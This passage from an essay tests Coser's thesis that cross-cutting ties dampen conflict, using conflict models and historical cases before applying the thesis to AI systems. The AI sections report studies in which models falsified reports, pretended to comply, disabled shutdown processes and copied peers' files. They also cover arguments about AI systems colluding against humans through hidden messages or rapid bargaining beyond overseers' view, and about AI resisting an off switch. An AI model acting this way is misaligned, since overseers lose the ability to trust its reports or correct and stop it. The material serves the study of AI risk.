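The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray modeled this idea in 2008, and *Identities in Conflict* (Genicot and Ray, 2024) restates their model in simpler form. In the model, each ethnic group contains the same proportions of rich and poor, so ethnicity and income cross perfectly and Selway's index would be 1. People can unite as a class to fight over one public budget or as an ethnic group to fight over another, but not both. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the fighters.

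Suppose 80% of the town are weavers, 80% of each trade are Protestant, and shepherds earn five times as much as weavers. The town has a church budget and a trade budget, and full control of either is worth 100 to each person on the winning side. In peacetime each church controls half the church budget, but the weavers control only 35% of the trade budget.

If the churches fight, each side's share of the fighters in the model matches its share of the population, so Protestants can expect 80 instead of 50. The rich bear the whole cost, so Protestant weavers gain the full 30, while Protestant shepherds pay the equivalent of 16 and gain 14. If the trades fight, the weavers must pay for their own side. Suppose giving up a coin hurts a weaver slightly more than twice as much as it hurts a shepherd. The weavers can then expect about 64, but the fight costs them 23, which leaves them with 41, a gain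 of only 6.

| | Protestant weavers | Protestant shepherds |
|---|---|---|
| Trades fight | +6 | −52 |
| Churches fight, town 80% Protestant | +30 | +14 |
| Churches fight, town 60% Protestant | +10 | −14 |

The last row shows why rich people might pay for a religious conflict they do not want. Protestant shepherds would prefer peace, but if they expect the weavers to unite against them, they lose much less in a religious fight than in a fight between trades. The Protestant weavers go along with it without having to be deceived, because they gain 10 instead of 6.

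The preference for ethnic conflict holds even when the numbers change a lot. Genicot and Ray consider a country where 70% of people are poor and 85% belong to the ethnic majority, roughly as in India. Poor members of the majority would still choose ethnic conflict if their class received only 15% of the class budget.

However, the model mainly predicts which line people will fight along if they fight at all. It does not imply that crossing lines cause fights. If the town were half Catholic and half Protestant, neither church could expect to win more than the half it already had, so neither would attack. Even the prediction about which line people will fight along is doubtful, since Siroky and Hechter found that class mattered more in societies like this one.

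A defender of Coser can also object that the model leaves out the ties he relied on. Nobody in it loses a friend, a customer or a place in the guild by fighting. The budgets change hands only through fighting, because the town has no elections, courts or bargaining. Coser required such institutions, and an observer could check for them before any violence began.

Bargaining might not be enough, though. Genicot and Ray point out that a society with several lines of division could face a challenge along each of them. In the earlier example of a town whose three lines all cross in pairs, Catholic weavers and Protestant shepherds live in the north and everyone else lives in the south. Suppose peace gives the town a total of 100 to share, and any one of these groups could get 70 by fighting: the Protestants, the weavers or the northerners.

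If only the Protestants and the weavers were a threat, the town could satisfy both by giving 70 to the Protestant weavers, who belong to both alliances. This is impossible once the northerners are a threat too. The three alliances need 210 in total, and each of the three groups that compose them belongs to two alliances, so its share counts twice. The groups therefore need at least 105, which is more than the town has. The chance of a new majority, which encouraged losers to be patient in the argument about shifting coalitions, here prevents any settlement from lasting.

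### Deadlier wars and fewer of them

Rwanda illustrates how rich and poor members of a group can combine in a conflict. *Social divisions and Conflict*, by Esteban and Mayoral, recounts how drought, falling coffee prices and civil war increased inequality among the Hutu in the years before the 1994 genocide. Hutu elites then incited violence against the Tutsi and promised those who took part the property of the people they killed. The campaign drew heavily on the unemployed and gang members. In Bosnia, "weekend warriors" worked in low-paid jobs during the week and fought at weekends. Money for a conflict can also come from abroad, as when Irish people in the United States helped to fund the IRA.

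Huber and Mayoral (2019) tested the argument across countries, using surveys of individuals to measure inequality within ethnic groups. They found strong evidence that conflicts between ethnic groups were more violent where this inequality was high. An unfinished earlier version, *Civil conflict and three dimensions of ethnic inequality* (Huber and Mayoral, 2012), draws on 232 surveys from 89 countries and shows how the measure relates to crossing lines.

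The analysis starts from the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient divides into three parts: inequality between the groups' average incomes, inequality within groups, and overlap, which grows as the income ranges of different groups coincide more.

If weavers earn 10 and shepherds 50 in the two original towns, each with 500 Catholics and 500 Protestants, both towns have a Gini coefficient of 0.33. In the town where all the Catholics are weavers, all of this inequality is between the religious groups. In the town where each group is half weavers and half shepherds, inequality between groups is 0, but inequality within groups and overlap are each 0.17 instead of 0.

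In the 2012 draft, countries with more inequality within groups had more conflict, while countries with more overlap between groups' incomes often had less. Huber and Mayoral suggested that people whose incomes overlap may also meet more often, which would support Coser's thesis. But a 2014 version of the paper found no significant effect of overlap, so the association between inequality within groups and conflict has held up better.

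*Triangulating Horizontal Inequality* (Cederman et al., 2015) objected that an analysis combining several surveys could hardly be conclusive. The surveys cover different countries and ask about income in different ways, so some of the apparent differences between countries may come from the questions. The size of the income gap also matters. If shepherds earned 11 and weavers 10, trade and religion could still cross perfectly, but the shepherds would have little spare money to pay anyone to fight, so crossing becomes dangerous in this way only when the gap is wide.

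These results can hold even though Gubler and Selway find that civil wars begin less often where income, region and religion cut across ethnicity. Esteban and Mayoral report that inequality within groups is strongly associated with how intense a war becomes, and more weakly with whether one begins. They suggest that a government may prefer to negotiate with a group that could sustain a destructive war. If so, a group with enough money and fighters would be less likely to end up in a war, but any war it did fight would last longer.

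Selection could produce the same pattern. If crossing lines prevent most rebellions, the few that start probably have unusually strong grievances or unusually good organisation. Those wars would be severe on average even if crossing did nothing to make them worse.

Whether countries with crossing lines lose fewer people to war overall depends on how much rarer and how much deadlier their wars are. If their wars were twelve times rarer, they would have to be twelve times as deadly to kill as many people in the long run, but if they were half as common, they would only have to be twice as deadly. Some crossing lines may also make war more likely to start. Kuhn and Weidmann, in *Unequal We Fight*, linked inequality within ethnic groups to a higher risk of civil war onset. They estimated that inequality from satellite images of lights at night, so their result does not depend on the same surveys.

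Fewer but deadlier wars would be a bigger problem for Coser than for later writers on civil war, because he predicted nearly the reverse, that conflicts in a society with crossing lines would be numerous and mild. The African evidence on segmentary lineages fits his prediction better, since the societies with aligned obligations had longer and bloodier conflicts. But those obligations were between kin, and the two studies measured different things.

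### Mixed marriages in Yugoslavia

Bosnia is a common counterexample to the thesis. Its population was 43% Muslim, 31% Serb and 17% Croat in the 1991 census, and many people lived in mixed towns. Randy Hodson, Duško Sekulić and Garth Massey reported in 1994 that Bosnia had been the most tolerant Yugoslav republic in a survey taken shortly before the country broke up. About 100,000 people died in the war that began in Bosnia in 1992.

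The ties may have been weaker than this suggests. Nikolai Botev found from official marriage records for 1962 to 1989 that about one marriage in eight in Yugoslavia was ethnically mixed, a share that hardly changed. Bosnia's figure was close to the national one. Census figures imply that about 68% of Bosnian marriages would have been mixed if people had chosen partners without regard to ethnicity. The anthropologist Tone Bringa lived in a village of Muslims and Croats in central Bosnia in the late 1980s, a few years before Croat forces drove out its Muslims in 1993. She found that neighbours from the two groups visited each other often but rarely intermarried.

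Regional differences give the thesis some support. Vojvodina, in northern Serbia, escaped the fighting, and more than a quarter of marriages there were mixed. In Kosovo, where war broke out in 1998, about one in twenty were. But Croatia had more mixed marriages than Bosnia and also went to war, and half a dozen regions are too few to separate the effect of intermarriage from that of other differences between them. For example, no war was fought over which state Vojvodina should belong to.

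Defenders of the thesis can also point out that outsiders did much of the killing. In the municipality of Vukovar in eastern Croatia, 44% of people were Croats and 37% Serbs in 1991. The Yugoslav army and Serb paramilitaries besieged the town that autumn. Marriages between local Croat and Serb families put no pressure on soldiers who came from elsewhere.

### When mediators become targets

Violence also makes a tie to the other side more dangerous to keep, and the danger can come from a person's own side. Josip Reihl-Kir, the police chief of Osijek, spent the spring and early summer of 1991 travelling between Croat and Serb villages to negotiate the removal of barricades. On 1 July, a reserve policeman from his own, Croat side shot him dead. In January 1993, Srđan Aleksić, a Serb, defended a Muslim acquaintance in the Bosnian Serb-held town of Trebinje. Serb soldiers beat him so badly that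 he died.

Such killings can drive away far more mediators than they kill. Suppose ten officers of the weavers' guild still meet across the religious line. The boldest would attend even alone, the second needs at least one companion, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The meetings are stable while all ten attend. If gunmen murder the boldest, the tenth has only eight companions left and stops coming. That leaves the ninth with seven when he needs eight, so he stops too, and the rest follow in turn. An observer who counted ten cross-cutting ties the week before would have had no sign that one murder could end them all.

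Some armed groups do this on purpose. Genicot and Ray cite an issue of the Islamic State's English-language magazine that described coexistence between Muslims and others in Western countries as a "grayzone" and set out a strategy to destroy it. The magazine predicted that persecution would drive Muslims out of those countries and into its own territory. A defender of the thesis could count this as some support, since extremists would have little reason to attack mixed communities that did not hinder them.

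Coser's conditions fit the Yugoslav case well. The dispute over whether Bosnia should remain in Yugoslavia, become independent or divide was about the groups' shared basis. Groups at war also demanded their members' complete loyalty, which Coser expected to weaken cross-cutting ties. The first condition was visible in advance, since Bosnian Serb politicians set up a separate assembly in October 1991, about six months before the war. The second became obvious only as people began to suffer for having friends on the other side.

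A dispute about the shared basis does not always lead to killing, however. Czechs and Slovaks disagreed about whether to share a state and separated peacefully at the start of 1993. Coser said only that such disputes threaten the structure of a relationship, and the shared state did end, but anyone using his condition to predict violence would have been wrong in this case.

### Neighbourhood ties in the Paris Commune

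Ties can also bring people into a fight they might have avoided. In March 1871, after Prussia defeated France, Paris rebelled against the national government, which withdrew to Versailles. The city elected its own council, the Commune, and relied on the National Guard, a citizen militia recruited by neighbourhood, for defence. In late May the government's army retook Paris and killed thousands of people.

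In 1991 the sociologist Roger Gould studied why some Paris districts resisted more strongly than others during the Commune of 1871. Most National Guardsmen served with their neighbours, but some had enlisted in battalions from another part of the city. Gould found that these enlistments linked the districts, so that resistance in one depended partly on resistance in the others. In *Insurgent Identities* (1995), he argued that people had fought more as neighbours and Parisians than as workers. Friendships in the newer outer districts crossed trades and often classes, and they helped to hold the rebellion together.

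A guardsman in such a district had obligations to people unlike himself. By Coser's argument, these obligations would restrain him, but they made it hard to stay at home when his neighbours went to the barricades. The ties worked much like those between brothers and male cousins in Otterbein's feuding societies, although the guardsman and his neighbours were not kin.

A defender of Coser's thesis would answer that a tie can restrain a conflict only if it connects people on opposite sides of it. These ties joined carpenters to shopkeepers and one district to another, but only within Paris, and the war was between Paris and Versailles. This is a good answer, but it means that nobody can tell whether a friendship between a carpenter and a shopkeeper will restrain a conflict or help recruit people into it until they know who will fight whom.

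Some ties across the line also mattered. On 18 March, soldiers sent to seize the Guard's cannon at Montmartre mixed with the crowd and refused to fire on it. Their refusal prevented a massacre that morning and allowed the rebellion to succeed. The government then moved its troops to Versailles, away from Parisians. At the end of April, Parisian Freemasons marched to the city walls to ask for a truce. Freemasonry had members on both sides, which gave them a way to talk, and the firing paused while the Masons' delegates went to Versailles. The government rejected their terms, and many of the Masons then declared for the Commune, bringing it new recruits.

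Two rival governments claimed the right to rule Paris, and they recognized no common court or assembly. So Coser's conditions of a shared basis and working institutions were both missing. There were signs of this before the fighting. In February's national elections, Paris voted for republicans while the country as a whole elected a largely monarchist assembly.

### Whether the thesis can be refuted

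Defenders of the thesis can therefore explain each of these failures by saying that the ties were too few, that they crossed the wrong line, that the dispute concerned the shared basis, or that outsiders did the killing. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they could explain away almost any war in a society with crossing lines. Defenders can just as easily explain peace in a society with reinforcing lines by crediting its institutions. If they choose among these explanations only after they know what happened, no outcome can count against the thesis.

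An observer could check some of these conditions earlier than others. Surveys can measure income gaps within groups years ahead, and it is usually clear whether a country has courts and elections that the losing side accepts. Whether rival leaders reject a common state often becomes clear some months before fighting starts. It is much harder to tell in advance whether mediators will keep meeting after the first murder, or which of many possible lines people will fight along. Marriage records and membership lists describe ties before conflict has made them hard to keep.

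Researchers could reduce the problem by borrowing the method anthropologists used to rate war in preindustrial societies. For each of several hundred disputes, including peaceful ones, two readers who did not know the outcome could read newspapers and speeches from the year before the dispute. They would record whether the parties accepted a common government, what institutions they were using and which organisations had active members on both sides. The thesis would fail if disputes that met all of Coser's conditions became severely violent as often as similar disputes without cross-cutting ties.

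## The memberships AI systems hold in firms and states

To test the thesis on conflict between humans and AI systems, researchers would again need to record in advance who belongs to which groups. An AI system can belong to at least five kinds:

| Group | What puts an AI system in it | Its human members |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | One developer gave its members largely the same training | None |
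| Developer | The company trained the system and can alter or withdraw it | Staff and owners |
| Deploying firm | The firm pays for the system's work | Staff, managers and owners |
| User | A person or team gives the system its tasks | That person or team |
| State | Its law governs the developer, the deploying firm or the data centre | Citizens and residents |

AI systems belong to firms and states only in a loose sense. A firm can replace one system with another in an afternoon, and nobody knows whether the replaced system has anything to lose. One system may also fall under the jurisdiction of several states, for example if a French bank uses an American company's model in an Irish data centre.

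Some of these groups are nested, like the circles in Simmel's transitional stage. Each model family has a single developer, and a person who uses an AI system at work usually belongs to the firm that deploys it. Memberships cross mainly because developers sell to competing customers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, compete for cloud-computing customers, but since November 2025 all three have sold access to Anthropic's Claude models. Google also develops a rival family, Gemini. When two of their customers sue each other, one copy of Claude might draft the claim while another drafts the defence. Memberships can also cross within a firm. Microsoft offers both Claude and OpenAI's models in its office software, so models from two families may work for the same employer.

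States can also divide AI systems by model. In 2026 the US government blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. According to Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, the government acted on a Friday night on verbal evidence, two days after Anthropic had asked for a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe AI. Anthropic said the capability that worried the government was widely available from other models. An order like this can affect every copy of a model at once, including copies that work for rival firms, while leaving other model families alone.

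### The index applied to two firms

Suppose two firms have 500 members each, counting both human employees and AI systems. For four possible mixes, Selway's index and the Rae–Taylor measure (the share of pairs who are together on one line and apart on the other) are:

| First firm | Second firm | CC | Rae–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 AI | 500 human | 0 | 0 |
| 450 AI, 50 human | 50 AI, 450 human | 0.2 | 0.18 |
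| 250 AI, 250 human | 250 AI, 250 human | 1 | 0.5 |
| 495 AI, 5 human | 495 AI, 5 human | 1 | 0.5 |

In the row that scores 0.2, each of the four combinations would have 250 members if firm and kind were unrelated. Each actual count differs from 250 by 200, which adds 200² / 250 = 160 to χ², for a total of 640. CC is then 1 − √(640 / 1,000) = 0.2. A dispute between these firms would be close to a dispute between humans and AI systems, although each side would have 50 members of the other kind.

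The last two rows have the same scores, although humans are half the members in one and 1% in the other. CC is the same because it depends only on whether the two firms have the same mix. The Rae–Taylor measure does depend on group sizes, but it is also the same because the two sorts of pairs it counts total 250,000 in both rows. With equal numbers of humans and AI systems, there are 125,000 pairs in which a human and an AI system share a firm, and another 125,000 in which two members of the same kind work for different firms. When AI systems are 99% of the members, the counts are 4,950 and 245,050.

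So nearly all the crossing measured by the Rae–Taylor score in the last row is between AI systems in rival firms. Every human there still has 495 AI colleagues, but each AI system has only five human colleagues. If cross-cutting ties restrain AI systems by giving them human associates, the relevant number is how many human colleagues each system has, which has fallen from 250 to 5 with no change in either score.

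CC also depends on whether copies of an AI system are counted separately. Suppose the two evenly mixed firms each have 500 humans and 500 copies of an AI system. If the second firm starts another 4,000 copies overnight to finish a large job, CC falls from 1 to 0.6, even though no human or AI system has changed firms. A researcher who counted each firm's AI system as one member, however many copies it ran, would record no change. Neither way of counting is obviously right. Counting copies makes sense if each can act separately, while counting systems makes more sense if all the copies would do the same thing.

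Having more model families would not make the human–AI line more cross-cut, because no human belongs to one. If a survey recorded every human's family as "none", the CC between family and the human–AI line would be 0 whether there were two families or twenty. Extra families can divide AI systems from one another, which may be useful, but only the other groups in the list can join AI systems to humans.

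### Whether AI systems would take the same side

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether the division between humans and AIs would matter more to AI systems than the divisions between firms, states and families. The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as a hostile out-group merely because it is different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, took the accusation seriously but thought Hanson relied too much on the assumption that training AI systems for human jobs would give them humanlike values.

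Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, commented on Carlsmith's essay that the essay had missed part of Hanson's point. Barnett wrote that smart people could in principle join forces and defeat everyone else, but they have different interests and do not think of themselves as a single group. He expects AI systems to be no more united, so he thinks most future struggles for power will be between groups that each include both humans and AI systems.

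Barnett concluded from this that nobody should treat many AI systems, or even many copies of one model, as a single agent, and that a conspiracy among them would be hard to organise because every system that learned of the plan might expose it. He also saw no strong reason to expect an AI system trained to detect deception by other systems to join them in deceiving humans.

The argument about exposure depends on how independently the systems decide. Suppose each system that hears of a plan has a 5% chance of reporting it. If 20 systems decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 100 systems it is 0.6%. But if the 100 are copies of one model and would all decide alike, the chance is still 95%. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for systems from 100 different families than for 100 copies from one family. Similarity could also help humans,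 since a family inclined to report plots would do so reliably in every firm that used it.

Real copies probably fall between these cases, because they have different instructions and see different information. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks current language models do not cooperate by default or treat other copies' tasks as their own. His example was a model that cooperated after finding a reason to think it would help with its own task. His view counts against treating a model family as a natural group today, but the example implies that copies would cooperate when their tasks gave them a reason.

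The comparison with smart people also has a weakness, because smart people have the same legal status as everyone else, whereas AI systems cannot own property or refuse work. If AI systems came to have aims of their own, they might all want to change this, whichever firm they worked for. Similarly, Barnett wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* in April 2024 that AI systems whose goals differ from ours will probably campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property. He thinks they would find this more promising than trying to overthrow governments, and that humans could gain from the trade.

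A campaign for AI rights would be a dispute about the line between humans and AI systems, the kind of dispute Coser thought most likely to threaten a relationship. But it need not put all humans on one side. Barnett supports giving AI systems legal rights, and firms that wanted to make contracts with them might agree. The campaign could resemble other disputes over rights, in which some people who already had the rights supported extending them to others.

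Some of Barnett's critics accept that AI systems might not unite but doubt that this would help humans. In the same discussion, Nick K. replied that Barnett was assuming many AI systems would reliably want what humans want. Without that assumption, Nick K. thought, the result could look much the same to humans even if the systems never formed a single coalition. For example, two AI factions could fight over a country without either caring what happened to its people. Carlsmith doubted that the laws and social pressures that now protect humans from violence would still work if AI systems held most of the power. The last two rows of the firms' table differ in this way, but neither index measures the difference.

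In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrated how AI systems might unite by comparing them to captive dragons that grow up, "look at each other and nod" and then burn their owners. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that imaginary animals cannot teach people how to make AI safe. They argued that AI systems will become powerful gradually, and that for a time they will be like Microsoft today, hard to control but unable to take over the world. In their view, developers could find and correct problems during that stage, as they have with successive language models.

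That reply could be right even if AI systems were united, provided that humans noticed the problem in time. Barnett could also be right about the divisions among AI systems even if the process of correction failed. The dragons have no employers, customers or courts in common with their owners, so the analogy leaves out every tie that might connect the two groups. But Barnett and colleagues did not try to show that real AI systems would value such ties.

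### A common-sense case for an alliance against humans

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) gives the most developed argument that AI systems hostile to each other could still combine against humans. It addresses a proposal to control very capable AI systems by setting them against each other, for instance by having one supervise another. The proposal assumes that systems with different goals will have no loyalty to each other and can therefore be induced to side with humans.

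The essay first reviews three reasons why this might fail. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that they could predict one another's actions and act together without discussing it. The essay compares them to two criminals who know each other well enough to give police the same alibi, while a third whom they barely know gives a different one. The systems might also inspect one another's code and build a new system that would pursue a weighted mixture of all their goals. Finally, they might hide messages in ordinary text where humans could not detect them.

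The essay calls these ideas plausible but unnecessary and gives a simpler reason. Powerful parties often negotiate with each other faster and more frequently than with weaker ones, so they have more chances to protect their interests. In the essay's example, a tribe tries to exploit the rivalry between two industrial nations by offering to help one trap the other. Before the tribe and that nation meet again, the two nations meet several times about other matters. The tribe's chosen partner hints at the offer to gain an advantage, the rival becomes suspicious, and the trap loses its value. The rival can then make a better offer than the tribe's, and the two nations agree to exploit the tribe together.

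This could happen without any sympathy between the nations, as long as they could revise their bargain many times while the tribe waits. If a human manager reviewed a negotiation between two AI systems once a day, and the systems exchanged one offer a second, they could make 86,400 offers between reviews. Membership records would list the manager and both systems in the same firm without showing how much of the bargaining took place in her absence.

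But frequent contact does not guarantee agreement. In Gluckman's account, the Nuer quarrelled most with the neighbours and in-laws they saw most. The argument also holds only if both AI systems gain more by sharing what humans own than by each keeping human support against the other, which speed alone does not ensure.

Commenters on *A Common-Sense Case* made two further objections. The first was that some AI systems would probably partly share human goals and could form a coalition with humanity. The others would have to combine against it, much as the Axis powers did against the Allies, and humans would then be the common interest that held one side together. The second was that many AI services handle a single request and keep no memory of it, so a copy has little opportunity to plan with anyone. That described much of the AI in use in 2023, but firms now run teams of agents that work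 together for hours or days and have more opportunity to plan together.

### Colonial powers and their allies

The essay also points out that colonisers from hostile nations cooperated in subduing the people they colonised. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, for example, European governments that had often fought one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part.

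A commenter replied that colonisers had mostly raced and fought one another, with different native peoples on each side. The commenter noted that in North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and thought their choice of allies was part of the reason.

Each description is accurate for a different period. While Britain and France competed for North America, native nations could obtain weapons, goods and promises from both. That became much harder after France gave up its claims on the mainland in 1763. Twenty years later, Britain made peace with the United States and ceded land where many of its native allies lived. The treaty did not mention those allies. Their alliance with Britain had cut across the line between Europeans and native peoples throughout the war, but it gave them no part in the settlement.

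Spain's conquest of Mexico is a harder test, because Spain's indigenous allies were on the winning side. When Hernán Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica (often called the Aztecs), in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Mexica for generations. The war alone showed little sign of a single division between Spaniards and indigenous people.

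Tlaxcala gained from the alliance. In 1535 the Spanish Crown promised never to hand it over to a private lord, and Tlaxcala's own council continued to govern it under Spanish supervision. Tlaxcalans fought in later Spanish campaigns, and in 1591 about 400 families moved north to settle the frontier in return for privileges including exemption from tribute. Coalition theory would predict much of this, because Spain continued to need Tlaxcalan soldiers and settlers.

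Other allies did less well. In 1560 the council of Huexotzinco, a neighbouring state that had also helped Cortés, wrote to Philip II to complain about its tribute, pointing out that Tlaxcala had at first fought the Spaniards while Huexotzinco never had. Even Tlaxcala had to pay tribute and supply labour. Epidemics killed most of the population of central Mexico, allies and enemies alike, and Spain ruled the country for three centuries.

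Alliances with the Spanish won better terms for at least one indigenous people. The Spanish still took power, and the alliances probably helped them do so, since Cortés could hardly have taken Tenochtitlan with only 900 men. By analogy, humans could help one group of AI systems defeat another, be treated fairly for a while and still lose control of what happened next. The Mexican evidence is less clear because disease also weakened indigenous societies, which no choice of ally could have prevented.

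Humans also have advantages over AI systems that Tlaxcala did not have over the Spaniards. Tlaxcala had not created the Spaniards, decided where they would work or written the laws they lived under. It could not have sent them home, whereas in 2026 the US government could still block two of the most advanced AI models over a weekend.

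## Whether each dampening mechanism would act on AI systems

Gluckman's Nuer husband gained his in-laws by marrying, had children who would suffer in a feud, and could not fight on both sides at once. All four mechanisms depend on facts like these. Some of these facts may not hold for AI systems, and the missing ones differ from one mechanism to the next.

### Loyalties that come from training

Divided loyalty dampens conflict only if members have something to protect in each group they belong to. People usually form such attachments by spending time in a group. An AI system's dispositions come largely from its training, which is mostly over before a firm deploys it, and from the instructions it receives for each task. A copy of a model that starts work at a bank has no history there. It will probably act for the bank if instructed to, just as another copy would act for the bank's opponent,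 and the bank could end its loyalty by changing one sentence of the instructions.

Training might instead give every copy some concern for humans in general, whichever firm it works for. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) had models gamble with tokens on behalf of themselves, a person or another AI system. Five of the nine models behaved differently depending on who would benefit, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or another system. Claude Opus 5 was most careful with a person's tokens, then its own, then another system's. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were also most careful with a person's tokens, but were more careful with another system's than with their own. These results give no sign that models favour AI systems over humans. However, a model gives up nothing by being careful with someone's tokens, whereas the Nuer husband had to refuse his own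 brothers.

### An allocation game with 64 agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether AI agents favour a group they belong to in name only. They took 64 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, gave them the role of pupils at one school, and split them at random into two groups. In each round an agent divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a two-row table. In one version of the table, column 1 gave 18 points to the pupil from the agent's own group and 6 to the pupil from the other group, while column 7 gave each 12. In the other two versions, favouring one pupil took roughly twice as many points from the other as the first gained, or half as many.

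When both pupils came from the same group, the average choice was between 6.5 and 6.9, close to the neutral column. When they came from different groups, it depended on who the outsiders were:

| Cost to the outsider of favouring one's own side | Outsiders are AI agents | Outsiders described as human |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the gain | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal to the gain | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half the gain | 2.84 | 6.95 |

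A meaningless label was enough to make agents favour their own side, but the bias vanished when they believed the outsiders were human. Wang and colleagues attribute its disappearance to a norm about humans that models learn in training and apply only when they think they are dealing with a human. The bias returned when agents doubted that the other group was human, and in the worst case the average choice fell to 2.22. A safeguard that kept unverified identity claims out of the agents' memories raised the averages to at least 6.70.

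This norm restrains conflict between humans and AI systems, but it is not one of Coser's mechanisms, because it doesn't depend on shared membership. It also might not apply in ordinary business. An agent that negotiates with another firm's purchasing agent is dealing with an AI system, although any loss will fall on the people who own or work for that firm.

The experiment used one fairly old model and no human participants. The agents may also have disagreed more than the averages show. In the version where outsiders lost half as much, the neutral column left both pupils with −2 points, while column 1 gave one pupil 19 and the other −14, a higher total. Agents who cared only about the total could have chosen opposite ends of the table, and their choices would still have averaged column 7.

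### A test with crossed memberships

In Wang and colleagues' game, the only division that mattered was between the two groups. When the outsiders were human, it was also the division between humans and AI agents, just as religion and trade coincide in the town where every Catholic weaves. The game therefore could not show whether agents treat humans differently when they share a group.

An experiment could test this by assigning AI agents and humans to two firms. In one version, the first firm would contain only AI agents and the second only humans. In the other version, each firm would be half AI agents and half humans. Each AI agent would then divide points between pairs of players, who could be human or AI and from its own firm or the other one.

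The most useful comparison would be between how agents treat a human from their own firm and a human from the rival firm. If they treated the two alike, working together would have had no effect beyond that of the norm about humans. Researchers should also compare how agents treat humans overall in the two versions. That second comparison needs some agents who doubt that the human players are real, because agents who were sure showed no bias that shared membership could reduce.

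Labels alone would be a weak imitation of working together. A better experiment would have agents and people complete tasks together for several weeks while the agents keep a record. It would also use models from several developers and include choices where generosity hinders the agent's own task.

Finally, each firm could instruct its agents to damage the other firm. Researchers would count how many agents objected, proposed a settlement or secretly held back. They would count open and secret resistance separately, because Gluckman's argument relied on people who openly pressed their own side to settle.

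### Protecting colleagues

Models sometimes resist instructions to protect another AI system. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) told eight leading models about their past dealings with another AI system and gave them tasks that could lead to its shutdown. Nobody asked the models to protect it, but all eight sometimes did. They put errors in their reports, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply or copied the other system's files to safety. They did this more often for systems that had been cooperative, up to 99% of the time.

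The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggested two explanations: a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". If solidarity were the cause, models should protect AI colleagues more than human ones.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this with four models. Each model's memory file described a colleague as cooperative, uncooperative or in between. The model then had to grade that colleague, who was either an AI agent facing shutdown or a human employee facing dismissal. The models did not protect AI colleagues significantly more than human ones. The replication also confirmed that models generally did more to protect cooperative colleagues, although for one model the rates differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points.

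This is the best evidence so far that current AI systems can meet the requirement for divided loyalty. A short record of working together was enough to create something like an attachment, including to humans. The two cases are not quite equivalent, because dismissal is less final than deletion. A test of four models in one setting could also easily miss a modest preference for AI colleagues.

The form of this loyalty is less encouraging, because a model that inflates a colleague's grade deceives the manager who has to decide, whereas the Tonga mother argued her case to her relatives openly. Developers have good reason to train this behaviour out of models, but doing so might also make models more likely to harm a colleague when told to. Coser's mechanism would need models that object openly and otherwise report truthfully.

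AI systems would also need lasting memory, since a system that keeps no record of past tasks has no continuing relationships with colleagues. Firms could give agents lasting memories and stable teams, but an employer preparing for a dispute could still delete the records that gave its agents a reason to hold back.

### Whether humans stay worth having as allies

Shifting coalitions can dampen conflict without any attachment between the parties. AI systems would have a reason to treat humans well as long as human support could decide some later dispute.

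How long that lasts depends on how disputes are settled. Suppose two rival groups of AI systems each hold 40% of the votes on some question and humans hold 20%. Any two of the three can form a majority, so humans are as useful an ally as either AI group. The same is true if humans hold 2% and the AI groups hold 49% each. But an AI group that reaches 51% no longer needs an ally. In a contest of force, where each side's chance of winning roughly matches its strength, there is no such threshold, and an ally with 2% of the strength adds very little to a side's chance of winning.

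Humans therefore stay valuable as allies longest under institutions that decide by vote. AI systems currently have no vote, so any group of them that wanted a new law would need human supporters. Giving each copy a vote would remove this protection, because a developer could make enough copies overnight to form a majority.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines whether humans could reach and keep bargains with AI systems that have roughly human-level abilities and goals that conflict with ours. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would normally prefer some division of it to fighting. If each side has a 50% chance of winning everything and war would destroy a fifth of it, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total to each. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both.

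The bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no division can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely between humans and AI systems, because nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory and there are no earlier wars between them to learn from. Humans may also be overconfident if they assume that AI systems will always be docile.

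A second problem arises even when both sides agree about the odds. AI systems are likely to grow stronger, so humans may doubt that a bargain made today will last. Suppose there is 1 unit to divide in each of two periods. A war in either period destroys a fifth of what is left to divide, and the winner takes the rest. Humans have an 80% chance of winning now but would have only a 30% chance later. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 units to them. If they wait, AI systems could give them the whole first unit, but would need to offer them only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 in the second period to avoid a war. The total of 1.24 is less than 1.28, so humans would do better to attack now. A promise to give humans 0.65 in each period would leave both sides better off than war, if humans could rely on it.

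Some likely disputes would make this worse, because settling them would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are whether AI systems should be allowed to improve themselves and whether humans should be allowed to switch them off. An AI system that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

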